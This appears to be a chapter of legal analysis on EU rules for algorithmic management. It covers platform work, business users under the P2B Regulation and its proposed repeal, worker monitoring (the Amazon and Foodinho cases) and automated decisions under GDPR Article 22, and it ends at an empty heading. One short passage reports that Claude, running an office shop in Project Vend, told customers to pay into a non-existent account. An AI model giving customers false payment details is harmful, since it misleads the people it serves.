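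The Greek law was vulnerable on either view because it gave a minister a power whose use nobody could predict. *AGET Iraklis* is therefore less of a threat to rules on software than its result suggests. A statute that let an inspectorate forbid "excessive" algorithmic management, without further criteria, would invite the same objection, but a ban on automatic dismissal that defined the term would not. *Alemo-Herron* remains a problem for laws that make a platform follow pay formulas set by a panel on which it has no say, because the platform could cite the case as a precedent.

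### The argument over regulation

Courts decide whether a restriction is permissible, but whether it is good policy is a political question. Employers and labour lawyers approach that question with different views of what the software changes.

In *Algorithmic management at work* (2023), the European employers' organisation BusinessEurope predicts that algorithmic management will raise productivity, speed up decisions and make work better organised. It also expects automation to improve safety by taking people out of dangerous places and helping to balance their workload. It concedes that the same tools can reduce workers' autonomy and intensify their work. It opposes new EU legislation, which it thinks would add red tape on top of the GDPR, the AI Act and the rules on platform work, and would prefer a code of ethical principles. It says uncertainty about regulation already discourages firms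 from adopting AI.

In 2023 BusinessEurope could say that few traditional workplaces used algorithmic management and that robust data were lacking, but the surveys of 2024 to 2026 make this harder to maintain. Its complaint about overlapping laws is stronger, because an employer that buys an AI recruitment system may have to assess it under data protection law and also meet the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. However, the same laws leave gaps elsewhere that this overlap does not fill.

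Labour-law scholars trace the problem to the employer's power to direct work. The law has long accepted that power, but it used to have practical limits. A supervisor could watch only a few people at a time, forgot most of what happened, and was there to answer when someone asked for a reason. Software removes those limits without any change in the contract. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Regulating AI at Work* (2026) argues that mass collection of data about workers widens the information gap between them and their employers, which makes their bargaining power more unequal. Atkinson and Collins, in *Algorithmic Management*, see longstanding problems of the employment relationship made worse. In 2022 the European Trade Union Confederation called for an EU directive on algorithmic systems at work.

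In *Regulating algorithmic management* (2023), Adams-Prassl and four colleagues also argue that employers can lose control, describing a loss of human agency that affects managers as well as workers. If a manager cannot say why the system selected someone for dismissal, it is unclear whose freedom a ban on automatic dismissal would restrict. Requiring a human decision does not solve every problem, however. De Micheli and colleagues found that systems that only assist managers often intensify work despite human oversight.

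Safety and productivity gains are good reasons to leave room for software that plans routes or balances workloads. They are much weaker reasons for letting it dismiss workers without human review, because little of the gain depends on automating dismissals.

### Testing a rule that a human must decide every dismissal

Suppose a food delivery platform automatically closes 200 couriers' accounts a month. For a courier, this amounts to dismissal. A new national law requires a person to make each of these decisions. The platform expects each case to take 20 minutes, or about 67 hours of work a month in total. It goes to court and invokes Article 16.

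The national law implements Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive, which contains the same requirement. The platform is therefore in effect challenging the directive, much as Sky did, and only the CJEU can declare a directive invalid. The law restricts the platform's freedom to conduct a business, since it dictates how the platform must take a business decision. It does not affect the essence of that freedom, because the platform can still close accounts and use software to find the cases and assemble the evidence.

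The platform has little ground to challenge the aim. In *AGET Iraklis*, the Court of Justice recognised the protection of workers as a legitimate aim, and Article 30 supports it. A human decision also stops a company from disowning responsibility for what its system did.

The platform should focus its argument on suitability. Adams-Prassl (2025) doubts in *Should we ban automated decisions?* that broad bans on automated decisions make sense, and warns that human intervention can sometimes be counterproductive. The platform might show that its reviewers agreed with the software in 196 of 200 cases in a trial, and that two of their four changes were mistakes. On those figures, human review delays decisions without making them more accurate overall.

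That evidence would weaken the case for the rule, but probably not enough to defeat it. The rule also aims to have an accountable person consider the courier's side, which an error rate does not measure. Adams-Prassl's alternative to broad bans includes targeted ones, and his example is the termination of an employment contract. How the platform ran the trial also matters. If reviewers spent two minutes on each case, the monthly review time would fall to about seven hours, but their agreement with the software would be very little evidence of what a proper review can find.

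A milder rule would be human review on request, after the account has closed. If 30 of the 200 couriers complained, review would take 10 hours instead of 67. A court following *Sky Österreich* would ask whether this rule protects couriers equally well. It does not, since couriers would lose income while waiting and some would never complain because they did not know how. Letting software close accounts in "clear" cases of fraud has a similar weakness, because the software would decide which cases are clear.

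The remaining step is to weigh the employer's costs against the couriers' interests. At 160 working hours a month, 67 hours is about two-fifths of one full-time job. If an hour costs the platform €40, it pays some €2,700 a month, or €13 per closure. If ten of the 200 closures are wrong and careful reviewers catch half of them, five couriers a month keep their livelihood, at a cost of about €530 each. A larger platform would pay more in total, but only because it was closing more accounts. Employers have also weakened their own cost argument, since BusinessEurope maintains that the GDPR already "effectively prohibits" fully automatic decisions in employment relationships. If so, the new rule adds little to what a law-abiding employer already spends. Adams-Prassl finds the GDPR's provision much less clear in practice, which is a reason for a specific rule.

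The platform's case is weak because the restriction is narrow and precise, the cost is modest, and the legislature has wide discretion. Better evidence that human review makes decisions worse could improve its chances, though more plausibly with legislators than with judges.

A platform would have a better argument about suspensions, which Article 10(5) also covers. Someone might report at three in the morning that a stranger is using a courier's account. If only a person may block the account, the platform needs someone available at all hours, which means about 730 hours of cover a month, or between four and five full-time jobs, however few cases arise. That is a heavy burden for a small platform, which could propose an automatic block for a few hours, with a human decision the next morning. But the courier would lose a night's earnings whenever the report was false, and the platform would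 have to convince the Court that its proposal protects couriers as well as the legislature's rule does.

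## Businesses and self-employed people managed by platforms

The freedom to conduct a business under Article 16 also belongs to firms and traders, such as restaurants and hotels, that offer goods or services to consumers through someone else's online platform. EU law calls them business users. They often depend on the platform's software for customers, and that software may determine who sees their offers and whether they can trade at all. In a dispute over such a decision, their freedom conflicts with the platform's freedom to choose its business partners, which Article 16 also protects.

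A business user probably cannot rely on Article 16 alone against a platform. The CJEU has not decided the point, but Article 16 contains the same kind of reference to national law that the union lost in AMS because of. The business user therefore needs legislation, such as Article 14(4) of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services, which obliges services to have due regard to users' Charter rights when they enforce their terms. A restaurant could argue that a platform that delists it over one disputed complaint disregards its freedom to conduct a business.

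### How ranking and suspension close a market

Customers rarely look far down a list. In 2017 the European Commission found that the top ordinary result in a Google search drew about 35% of clicks and the first result on the second page about 1%. It fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results, and the CJEU upheld the fine in 2024.

A business can lose its place on a platform without anyone deciding to exclude it. For example, a restaurant might take €9,000 a week, €5,400 of it through one delivery app that ranks restaurants by rating, delivery speed and recent orders.

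1. The app is short of couriers for a week, so meals arrive late and the restaurant's rating drops.
2. The formula moves the restaurant from third place to fifteenth, below the first screen.
3. Fewer people see it, and its orders through the app halve.
4. The low number of recent orders keeps it in fifteenth place after the couriers return.
5. To climb back, it has to buy advertising in the app or offer discounts, and so earns less on orders it used to get anyway.

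Each factor in the formula is reasonable by itself. Customers want quick deliveries, for example. The harm arises because the factors feed back into each other and there is no other way to reach the same customers.

Suspension harms a business faster. If a fraud filter wrongly flags a run of refunds and hides the restaurant's menu for ten days, the restaurant loses about €7,700 in sales. It cannot write to its regular customers, because the app holds their contact details, and it cannot take its ratings to a rival app. When the menu reappears, the restaurant ranks lower because it has had no orders for ten days.

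### Reasons, notice and complaints

The Platform-to-Business Regulation (2019/1150), or P2B Regulation, has applied since July 2020 to platforms of every size that connect traders with consumers. Under Article 5, a platform must set out in its terms the main parameters of its ranking and why they matter more than others, but it does not have to disclose the algorithm. A restaurant can therefore learn that speed affects its ranking, but not why it fell on a particular day. Article 7 requires the platform to disclose any better treatment of its own products.

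Article 17 of the DSA also requires a platform to give individual reasons for a fall in ranking, but only when it demotes an offer because it considers the offer illegal or contrary to its terms. This duty does not cover a fall that results from the ordinary working of the formula.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), also from 2022, goes further by regulating the ranking itself. Article 6(5) forbids gatekeepers from ranking their own products above similar ones from other firms, and requires fair and non-discriminatory ranking conditions. Gatekeepers are very large platforms designated by the Commission, such as Google, Amazon and Booking. The usual threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, so the rule does not help a restaurant on an ordinary delivery app.

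Article 4 of the P2B Regulation requires a platform that suspends a business to give it a statement of reasons, including the specific facts, by the time the suspension takes effect. If the platform ends its whole service to a business, it must give 30 days' notice, with exceptions for repeated breaches and legal obligations. A temporary suspension needs no advance notice, so a restaurant can still lose its listing during a Friday evening's trade. Article 17 of the DSA also requires platforms to give reasons for suspensions over illegal content or breaches of terms, and to state whether they used automated means.

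The restaurant can then complain to the platform free of charge, under Article 11 of the P2B Regulation or Article 20 of the DSA. Article 20 gives the restaurant at least six months to complain and prohibits the platform from deciding the complaint by automated means alone. Article 21 lets the restaurant take the dispute to a certified independent body, which normally has 90 days to decide and cannot bind the platform. Small platforms do not have to offer any of these complaint procedures.

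None of these procedures reopens the account while it is pending. A restaurant losing €770 a day needs an urgent court order, which it must seek under national law.

### The plan to repeal the P2B Regulation

The P2B Regulation was still in force in early December 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed repealing it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The Commission's reasoning, as Göhsl (2026) summarises it in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, is that the DSA has made large parts of the regulation redundant.

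National governments have pushed for a smaller cut. On 21 May, the Council of the EU (2026), which represents them, circulated a compromise text that would delete some articles and keep the rest permanently.

| P2B provision | Commission's proposal | Council's May text |
|---|---|---|
| Clear terms and notice of changes (Art. 3) | Repeal | Keep |
| Reasons and notice for suspension or termination (Art. 4) | Keep until end of 2032 | Keep |
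| Ranking parameters (Art. 5) | Repeal | Keep |
| Disclosure of better treatment for own products (Art. 7) | Repeal | Keep |
| Explanation of bans on cheaper offers elsewhere (Art. 10) | Repeal | Delete |
| Internal complaints (Art. 11) | Keep until end of 2032 | Keep |
| Mediation (Arts. 12–13) | Repeal | Delete |
| Court action by associations (Art. 14) | Repeal | Delete |
| Enforcement by member states (Art. 15) | Keep until end of 2032 | Keep |

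Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands argue against full repeal in an informal position paper, the *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus*. They accept that the laws overlap in places, but point out that the DSA's complaint procedure covers only illegal content and breaches of terms, so a business user whose listing disappears through a technical fault could not use it. Most platforms are not gatekeepers, so the DMA would not fill the gap. Enforcement would also move further from business users, because the main supervisor under the DSA is usually the authority of the country where the platform is based.

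The four governments also report a growing number of complaints, "a notable number" of them about ranking and about platforms favouring their own products. They give no figures and mention no court cases.

Business users seem to have made little use of the regulation in court. Platforms brought the best-known CJEU cases involving it. In May 2024 Airbnb, Amazon, Google and others successfully challenged Italian rules that required foreign platforms to register with the national regulator, among other duties. Italy had defended the rules as a way of enforcing the regulation.

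A lack of lawsuits is weak evidence that the regulation achieves nothing. A duty to give reasons can have an effect without a court case, and a seller may hesitate to sue the company that brings in most of its customers. Article 14 addresses this reluctance by letting associations sue in the sellers' place. Deleting it, as both texts propose, would probably make lawsuits even rarer.

The outcome remains open. According to the Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026), governments were converging on the P2B provisions by June, though many objected that the Commission had not assessed the omnibus's likely effects. That month, Tar (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers seek to preserve data rules, oppose repeal of business regulation* that amendments in the European Parliament's legal affairs committee also opposed repeal.

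The Council agreed its position on the whole omnibus on 21 October. Parliament still had no position and had more than 1,000 amendments to consider, as Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. In December, Parliament's talks were on hold because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, was divided, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a news item from the Swedish employers' confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv.

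Repeal would also affect the DMA, which borrows its definitions of "online intermediation services" and "online search engines" from the P2B Regulation. The Commission's proposal would postpone this problem by keeping those definitions until the end of 2032. Göhsl wants legislators to rewrite them, because they may not cover newer services. For example, an AI shopping agent can buy from a retailer's website on a customer's behalf without a contract with the retailer, so it may not count as an intermediary. If it does not, a retailer that the agent never chooses would have no right to know how the agent compares offers.

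### What self-employed people gain

Freelancers and self-employed couriers may have more protection than a restaurant, because several laws treat them partly as workers. The Platform Work Directive extends most of its rules on automated systems to everyone who works through a digital labour platform, including people who remain self-employed after its presumption of employment is applied. They have a right to information about the systems, human oversight and protection from automatic account closure. The directive's rules on health and safety and on consulting workers apply only to platform workers, who have or are presumed to have an employment relationship.

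Whether self-employed people can get human review under Article 11 of the directive depends on who their customers are. The article excludes anyone who is also a business user under the P2B Regulation. A self-employed cleaner who finds households through an app is probably a business user, and so must use the P2B complaint procedure instead. A freelance designer who works only for companies is not a business user and can ask for human review under the directive.

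If the EU repealed the P2B Regulation without amending the directive, the cleaner could lose one procedure without gaining the other. This helps explain why the Commission would keep the regulation's Articles 4 and 11 until 2032.

Article 15 of the directive lets representatives of self-employed people use some of the rights that workers' representatives have. They can obtain the platform's data protection impact assessment and information about its automated systems, and ask for a review of a decision, but only to protect people's personal data. A couriers' association could use Article 15 to find out which data are used to calculate pay, but not to negotiate a higher rate.

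Negotiating a rate raises a problem of competition law. EU law treats self-employed people as businesses, so an agreement among them on minimum fees can look like a price-fixing cartel. The Commission's 2022 guidelines on collective agreements remove much of that risk for the solo self-employed, meaning people without an employment contract who rely mainly on their own labour. They place three groups outside the cartel ban when they bargain over working conditions:

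- people who earn at least half their work income from one client;
- people who work side by side with employees;
- people who work through digital labour platforms.

The Commission also promises not to act against other solo self-employed people who bargain with a much stronger client, such as one with at least ten staff or a turnover above €2 million. That promise does not bind national courts, and the guidelines do not oblige a platform to negotiate. They also do not help the restaurant, which depends on its staff and premises as well as its owner's labour, or a landlord who lets rooms through a website.

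### Equality and the choice of contractor: TP

In *TP* (C-356/21), decided in January 2023, the CJEU rejected a version of the argument that freedom of contract lets a client drop a freelancer for any reason. J.K., who was self-employed, edited trailers and other material for Poland's public television company from 2010 to 2017 under a series of short contracts. In December 2017 he and his partner published a Christmas music video on YouTube that promoted tolerance towards same-sex couples. Two days later the company cancelled his next week of shifts, and gave him no further contract.

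Polish law banned discrimination based on sexual orientation in self-employed work but exempted the free choice of a contracting party. The Court held that the EU's equality directive did not allow this exception. The directive protects access to self-employment and, in the Court's reading, the conditions under which such work ends. The Court accepted that Article 16 protects the choice of a business partner, but held that this freedom is not absolute. If a client could refuse a contract because of someone's sexual orientation, the ban would lose its practical effect.

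Under the ruling, a platform whose software offers fewer jobs to older or disabled freelancers cannot defend itself simply by saying that it may choose its contractors. The freelancer still has to bring evidence of discrimination. The ruling protects only people who do the work personally, whom the Court distinguished from those who merely supply goods or services, so it excludes most business users. If an app delists a restaurant owner because of his religion, he would need another legal basis.

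### When software runs the firm

A company can delegate far more to software than rankings and rotas. *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the AI developer Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and answered customers, while staff of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, filled the shelves. The shop lost money, and for a time the model told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

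A European delivery company that gave a similar system control over its workforce would still be the employer. The EU's 1989 framework directive on health and safety defines an employer as a "natural or legal person" who has an employment relationship with the worker and responsibility for the business. Software is neither a natural nor a legal person. It cannot own property or be sued, so the company owes the wages and is responsible for the rotas, even if software drew them up.

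Company law also makes the same people responsible. The details vary between member states, but directors are human beings or, in some countries, other companies. They can delegate tasks but must still supervise them. A director who gave an agent control of hiring and never checked the results could be liable to the company for its losses, and in some cases to creditors or the tax authorities.

If the agent dismisses a driver because faulty location data showed missed deliveries, the driver brings the claim against the company, which may then try to recover its loss under its contract with the software's supplier. The driver would rarely have a direct claim against the supplier. The EU's new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but they compensate for harm such as injury and damaged property, not for a lost job.

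A driver who wins in court against a company run by software may be unable to collect, because the company may have few assets and no staff beyond its drivers. EU law requires member states to have a fund that pays employees at least part of their unpaid wages if their employer is insolvent, but a self-employed driver cannot claim from it.

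## Limits on monitoring workers

A company needs data about people before its software can rank, schedule or dismiss them, and Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter, on private life and personal data, restrict what the company may collect. Article 8 requires anyone who uses personal data to do so fairly, for specified purposes, and with the person's consent or another basis laid down by law. Under the GDPR, an employer has to establish how a monitoring system meets these requirements before switching it on.

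### Purpose, legal basis and necessity

A supermarket chain that wants to track its delivery vans must first state a specific purpose. "Improving efficiency" is too vague, because almost any data could serve it. "Telling customers when their groceries will arrive" is specific enough, but the chain cannot then simply reuse the same records to appraise drivers, because that is a different purpose.

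The chain also needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. Processing data to pay wages can rest on the employment contract, and recording working hours on a legal obligation. Most other monitoring by private employers rests on "legitimate interests". The employer must have a genuine and lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the workers' interests and rights do not outweigh it.

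Consent is also on the list but is rarely valid at work, because it must be free and a driver who fears losing shifts is not free to refuse. The Italian data protection authority took the same view of formally self-employed couriers in its decision against the delivery company Foodinho (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024*, 2024). It held that consent is generally invalid wherever one side of a working relationship has much more power, whatever the contract is called. An employer can still rely on consent when refusal has no adverse consequences, for example to put someone's photograph on the intranet.

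The necessity test applies to each item of data an employer collects, each person who can see it and each day it is stored. For example, an employer that wants to estimate arrival times may need a van's position only every few minutes, and does not need the driver's position after the shift.

Article 9 of the GDPR sets a stricter rule for special categories of data, including health data, trade union membership and biometric data used to identify someone. Employers may not process these data unless an exception applies. The main exception for employment allows processing that is necessary to meet obligations or exercise rights under employment law, but only if EU law, national law or a collective agreement authorises it and provides safeguards. In a 2022 case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests (C-184/20), the CJEU held that Article 9 also covers data that reveal sensitive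 information indirectly. A location log that shows weekly stops at a dialysis clinic or a union office may therefore fall under Article 9.

### National rules and collective agreements

Article 88 of the GDPR lets member states adopt "more specific rules" on employees' data, by law or through collective agreements. The rules must include suitable and specific measures to protect workers' dignity and fundamental rights, particularly where employers monitor staff or share data within a corporate group.

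The CJEU first interpreted this condition in C-34/21, decided in March 2023. During the pandemic, schools in the German state of Hesse streamed lessons by video without asking the teachers for consent. The state relied on a law that allowed employers to process data "necessary" for the employment relationship, and a teachers' staff committee objected. The Court held that a national rule cannot count as more specific if it merely repeats the GDPR's general conditions. National courts must disregard such a rule unless it qualifies as a legal basis under another part of the GDPR. Germany's federal law contained almost the same sentence, so the ruling affected private employers across the country.

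A company agreement cannot lower the GDPR's standard of protection. In C-65/23, a German company tested the cloud-based personnel software Workday with real employee data. Its agreement with the works council allowed it to transfer data such as names and work telephone numbers, but it also sent salaries, home addresses and tax numbers to its parent company's server in the United States. The CJEU held in December 2024 that such agreements must comply with the GDPR's general rules, including those on necessity, and that courts can fully review whether they do. In 2025, Germany's Federal Labour Court awarded €200 to the employee who brought the case, who had asked for €3,000.

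Italy has a much older rule of this kind. Under Article 4 of its 1970 Workers' Statute, an employer may install equipment that can monitor workers remotely only for organisational or production needs, safety or the protection of company property. The employer also needs an agreement with union representatives or, failing that, a permit from the labour inspectorate. Foodinho argued that Article 88 of the GDPR imposes duties only on states. Garante Privacy replied that the GDPR provides for fines when a company breaches national rules adopted under that part of the regulation.

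### Private messages: *Bărbulescu*

The European Court of Human Rights considered an employer's monitoring of workplace messages in *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017). Bogdan Bărbulescu, an engineer in charge of sales, had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company banned private use of its equipment. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for about a week, then confronted him with a 45-page transcript that included intimate exchanges with his brother and fiancée. It dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

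The Strasbourg court found, by eleven votes to six, that Romania had failed to protect his private life and correspondence. An employer may restrict private messages but cannot reduce private social life at work to nothing. National courts must examine:

- whether the employer told the worker clearly, and in advance, that it might monitor messages and how;
- how far the monitoring went, including whether it covered the content or only the flow of messages, how long it lasted and how many people saw the results;
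- what reasons the employer had, with weightier ones needed for reading content;
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked;
- what the consequences were for the worker, and how the employer used the results;
- what safeguards existed, in particular against reading content without prior notice.

The Romanian courts had not established whether Bărbulescu knew that his employer might read the content of his messages, and a ban on private use is not a warning that this could happen.

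The criteria also apply to location tracking. In *Gramaxo v Portugal* (2022), a pharmaceutical company dismissed a sales representative partly on the basis of GPS data from his company car. The Strasbourg court found no violation, by four votes to three. The representative knew about the device, and the Portuguese appeal court had allowed the company to use only the distances driven. The close vote suggests that a company relying on a full record of someone's movements would be less likely to win.

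### Practices banned outright

Weighing interests case by case leaves employers and workers unsure what is allowed, so EU lawmakers have banned some practices altogether. Article 7 of the Platform Work Directive contains the longest list of bans and also protects self-employed people. The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition covers only that practice but applies in all workplaces.

| Practice | Digital labour platforms | Other employers |
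|---|---|---|
| Inferring emotions from a face or voice | Banned | Banned if AI does it, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Inferring emotions from the wording of messages | Banned | GDPR's general rules |
| Processing data about private conversations, including those with worker representatives | Banned | GDPR's general rules and the *Bărbulescu* criteria |
| Collecting data while a person is neither working nor offering to work | Banned | GDPR's general rules, which make it hard to justify |
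| Predicting union activity or the use of other fundamental rights | Banned | GDPR's general rules, and Article 9 if the data reveal union membership |
| Inferring ethnic origin, migration status, beliefs, health, disability or sexual orientation | Banned | Article 9 for most of these |
| Identifying a person by searching a biometric database | Banned | Article 9 and national law |

The directive's bans apply to processing by automated monitoring or decision-making systems. The ban on off-duty data does not cover a courier who is logged in and waiting for an order, because that courier is offering to work. The platform may still track the courier during that time if the GDPR allows it.

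Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act has forbidden selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data such as faces, voices or typing patterns. A call centre may not analyse its employees' voices to detect anger, but the ban does not stop it from analysing customers' voices. The ban also does not cover software that estimates employees' mood from the words in their emails.

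The Commission reads the medical and safety exception narrowly, excluding general stress monitoring and systems meant to detect burnout. A camera that detects a lorry driver falling asleep does not need the exception, because fatigue and pain are physical states under the Act, not emotions. The directive has no comparable exception, and its ban covers any data on a person's emotional or psychological state, whether or not the software counts as AI.

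The European Parliament wants a broader list of bans that covers all workers. Until such bans become law, a warehouse picker's protection depends mostly on weighing the employer's interests against the worker's, and the Amazon case shows how unpredictable the result can be.

### Amazon's warehouse scanners

In December 2023 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million. The company runs Amazon's large French warehouses, which had about 6,200 employees and 21,000 temporary workers in 2019, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*. Workers carried scanners that gave them instructions and recorded each item they received, stored, picked or packed. For quality alone, Amazon used the scans to monitor 43 indicators. It sent workers an "awareness letter" if they had too much idle time or if their performance fell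 by more than 10% from one week to the next.

CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) accepts that Amazon's volume of orders and its delivery targets can justify a scanner system. CNIL objected to three indicators and to keeping all the data for 31 days. Amazon appealed to the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, which ruled on 23 December 2025. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* quotes the court's reasoning on each indicator.

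| Indicator | What triggered it | CNIL's objection | Council of State's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stow machine gun" | Scanning an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one | It tracked storage work to the nearest second | It identified likely errors and did not make anyone work faster |
| "Idle time" | No scan for ten minutes or more | Workers might have to justify any interruption | It ignored shorter pauses and did not govern statutory breaks |
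| "Latency under ten minutes" | No scan for one to ten minutes | Even very short pauses became visible | It covered only the periods just before and after breaks |

The CNIL found that the three indicators had no valid legal basis, because Amazon's legitimate interests did not outweigh such close surveillance. Supervisors already had plenty of real-time data to spot problems. ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a digest of national rulings, reports that the Council of State disagreed, holding that the indicators did not go beyond what Amazon needed or excessively restrict workers' rights to private life and to healthy and safe working conditions.

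The CNIL and the court differed partly because they framed the question differently. The CNIL stressed the combined effect of permanent, exhaustive measurement, which it said put workers under continuous pressure. The court defended each indicator on the grounds that it was rarely triggered. The CNIL's approach seems closer to a worker's experience, since workers are subject to several indicators at once. But the court had a point about the first indicator, which flagged people for working too fast, not too slowly.

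The Council of State ruled against Amazon on data storage, agreeing with the CNIL that the company had not shown why it needed to keep every indicator for 31 days. It called this serious negligence. The CNIL thought that real-time data and, for example, weekly totals would be enough to help, reassign, train and assess staff. A picker who scans 120 items an hour in seven-hour shifts would generate 18,480 time-stamped records over 22 shifts, where four or five weekly summaries might do. Amazon did not contest several smaller breaches, including poor information for temporary workers and weak security for its video surveillance. The court reduced the fine to €15 million.

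During the proceedings, Amazon had promised to cut storage to seven days. It also said it would switch off the speed signal and raise the idle-time alert from 10 to 30 minutes, SecurityWeek reported. The ruling leaves Amazon free, at least under the GDPR, to reverse the changes to the indicators. The Council of State declined to refer the case to the CJEU because it saw no reasonable doubt about the law. This is surprising, since a specialist regulator, the CNIL, had reached the opposite conclusion. Courts in other member states could still side with the CNIL.

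### Foodinho's couriers

Foodinho runs the Glovo delivery app in Italy. On 1 October 2022 Sebastian Galassi, one of its couriers, died after a road accident in Florence during a delivery. An employee disabled his account, and the system automatically sent him a message about the deactivation. Press reports of that message led the Italian authority to investigate. In November 2024 it fined Foodinho €5 million for many breaches affecting more than 36,500 couriers. Some concerned automated decisions, and several concerned monitoring.

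Foodinho's app collected couriers' locations outside their booked shifts when it was running in the background and, until August 2023, when it was closed. It also sent locations to other companies, including Google and the messaging service Braze, without the couriers' knowledge. Foodinho said it had not known about some of these transfers, which came from other firms' code in its app. Garante Privacy treated that ignorance as gross negligence.

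Foodinho also made couriers take selfies for facial recognition, to stop people from renting out their accounts to exploited workers. Couriers who failed the check could not book new shifts. Article 9 requires this use of biometric data to be authorised by law, and the authority found no Italian law that did so. It added that Foodinho had suspended the checks for more than seven months without closing the service, and that a courier could pass the check and then hand the phone to someone else. Article 9 remains important for platforms because the Platform Work Directive's biometric ban would probably not cover such checks, which compare couriers with their own earlier photographs and do not search a database for a match.

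Foodinho kept recordings of calls and chats for three years, and most other data for ten years after a courier left. It argued that the data might still be useful for tax, social security or legal claims. The authority replied that this was not enough and that the company must link each storage period to a specific purpose. It also found that 321 people could see couriers on a live map, though the company had not properly assessed who needed access.

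Foodinho's broadest defence was that location tracking and scoring are intrinsic to app-based delivery. The authority rejected this because the company had chosen to organise the work that way. It also found that Foodinho had neither a union agreement nor a permit for remote monitoring under the Workers' Statute. The authority banned the facial recognition and ordered Foodinho to delete the biometric data, switch off background tracking and show an icon whenever GPS is active.

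The authority had already fined Foodinho in 2021 and noted that the company had made no significant changes since. This time Foodinho said it would comply and pay a reduced fine, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Privacy Supervisor sanctions Foodinho for personal data breaches*. Italian law sets the reduced amount at half, or €2.5 million, about €68 per courier. The authority gave Foodinho another 90 days to make most of the changes.

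### Where data protection law stops

Neither regulator decided how fast anyone should have to work. Suppose a warehouse raises its target from 100 parcels an hour to 140. It stores only a weekly total for each worker, similar to what the CNIL suggested to Amazon. It explains to everyone how it counts and deletes the totals after three months. A data protection inspector might find nothing wrong, even if most of the staff could not keep up without skipping breaks.

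Regulators and courts can consider working conditions to some extent under data protection law, as the CNIL and the Council of State did when they weighed Amazon's interests. But the harm they assessed came from measuring the work. If the harm comes from the work target itself, the worker needs to rely on Article 31 of the Charter and the health and safety laws that give effect to it.

Data rights are also awkward for employees to use. Wolters Kluwer points out that the GDPR relies heavily on individuals to enforce their rights, which at work would mean challenging their own superiors. The CNIL avoided that problem by inspecting the warehouses itself, much as a labour inspector would, but the final ruling came six years after its November 2019 inspections.

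Deleting data early can weaken a worker's complaint about targets. A warehouse picker who says the pace left no time to go to the toilet could use the scanner's minute-by-minute log as evidence. If the employer keeps only weekly totals, the picker has to request a copy of the log before the employer deletes it.

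## Decisions taken without a human

An employer that collects data lawfully cannot always let software make decisions from that data without a human. Article 22 of the GDPR gives everyone the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Although the article is worded as a right, the CJEU treats it as a general prohibition, so it applies even if the worker has not objected.

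### How Article 22 works

Suppose a staffing agency's app gives every temporary warehouse worker a reliability score and offers shifts only to those who score at least 60. One worker, Tomas, misses two shifts, and his score falls from 71 to 58. The app stops offering him shifts, and nobody at the agency looks at his case.

Article 22 covers only decisions, but the CJEU gives "decision" a broad meaning, which can include the result of a calculation. The agency might argue that it has not taken a decision, since Tomas is still on its books, but that argument would probably fail.

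The decision must also be based solely on automated processing, as this one clearly is. If a member of staff had clicked "confirm", the agency would have to show that this was more than a token gesture. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities issued in 2017 and revised in 2018, that person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

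Ending someone's contract has legal effects. Tomas still has his contract, but losing all his income from the agency is similarly significant. Losing one shift probably would not be.

Even then, the agency may automate the decision if this is necessary for its contract with the worker, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the worker explicitly consents. As with monitoring, consent is rarely valid. Under the guidelines, "necessary" has a strict meaning, but an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need software to draw up a shortlist. The agency could hardly claim such a need if a dozen people a week fall below 60, since a supervisor could review those cases in a morning. To use health data or other special categories of data, the agency would need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

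If the agency can rely on the contract or on consent, it must let Tomas give his side of the story, contest the decision and have a person intervene on request. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. But under any of these exceptions the software may decide first, and Tomas could be out of work for weeks before anyone reviews his case.

### When a score counts as the decision

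Employers often let software calculate a score and leave the last step to a manager. *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), which the CJEU decided in December 2023, makes it harder to rely on that step as proof that a human decided. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay a loan. A woman whom a lender had turned down asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrets, and said that the lenders took the decisions.

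The CJEU held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the refusal counted as a decision, Article 22 of the GDPR would not apply to SCHUFA, while the lender could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

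In recruitment, too, a testing company may itself be taking automated decisions if it scores applicants and an employer interviews only those who score above 70. The testing company would then need its own exception, and it usually has no contract with the applicants to rely on. But many suppliers process data only on the employer's instructions, and then the employer is responsible for both the score and the rejection.

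The Court did not say how much reliance is too much. An employer whose managers reject 97 of the 100 lowest scorers will find it hard to argue that they decide independently. Still, a high rate of agreement does not prove that the managers rely on the scores, because they may have rejected people for the same reason the software scored them low, such as a missing driving licence. An employer could strengthen its case with records of what else the managers looked at.

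### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

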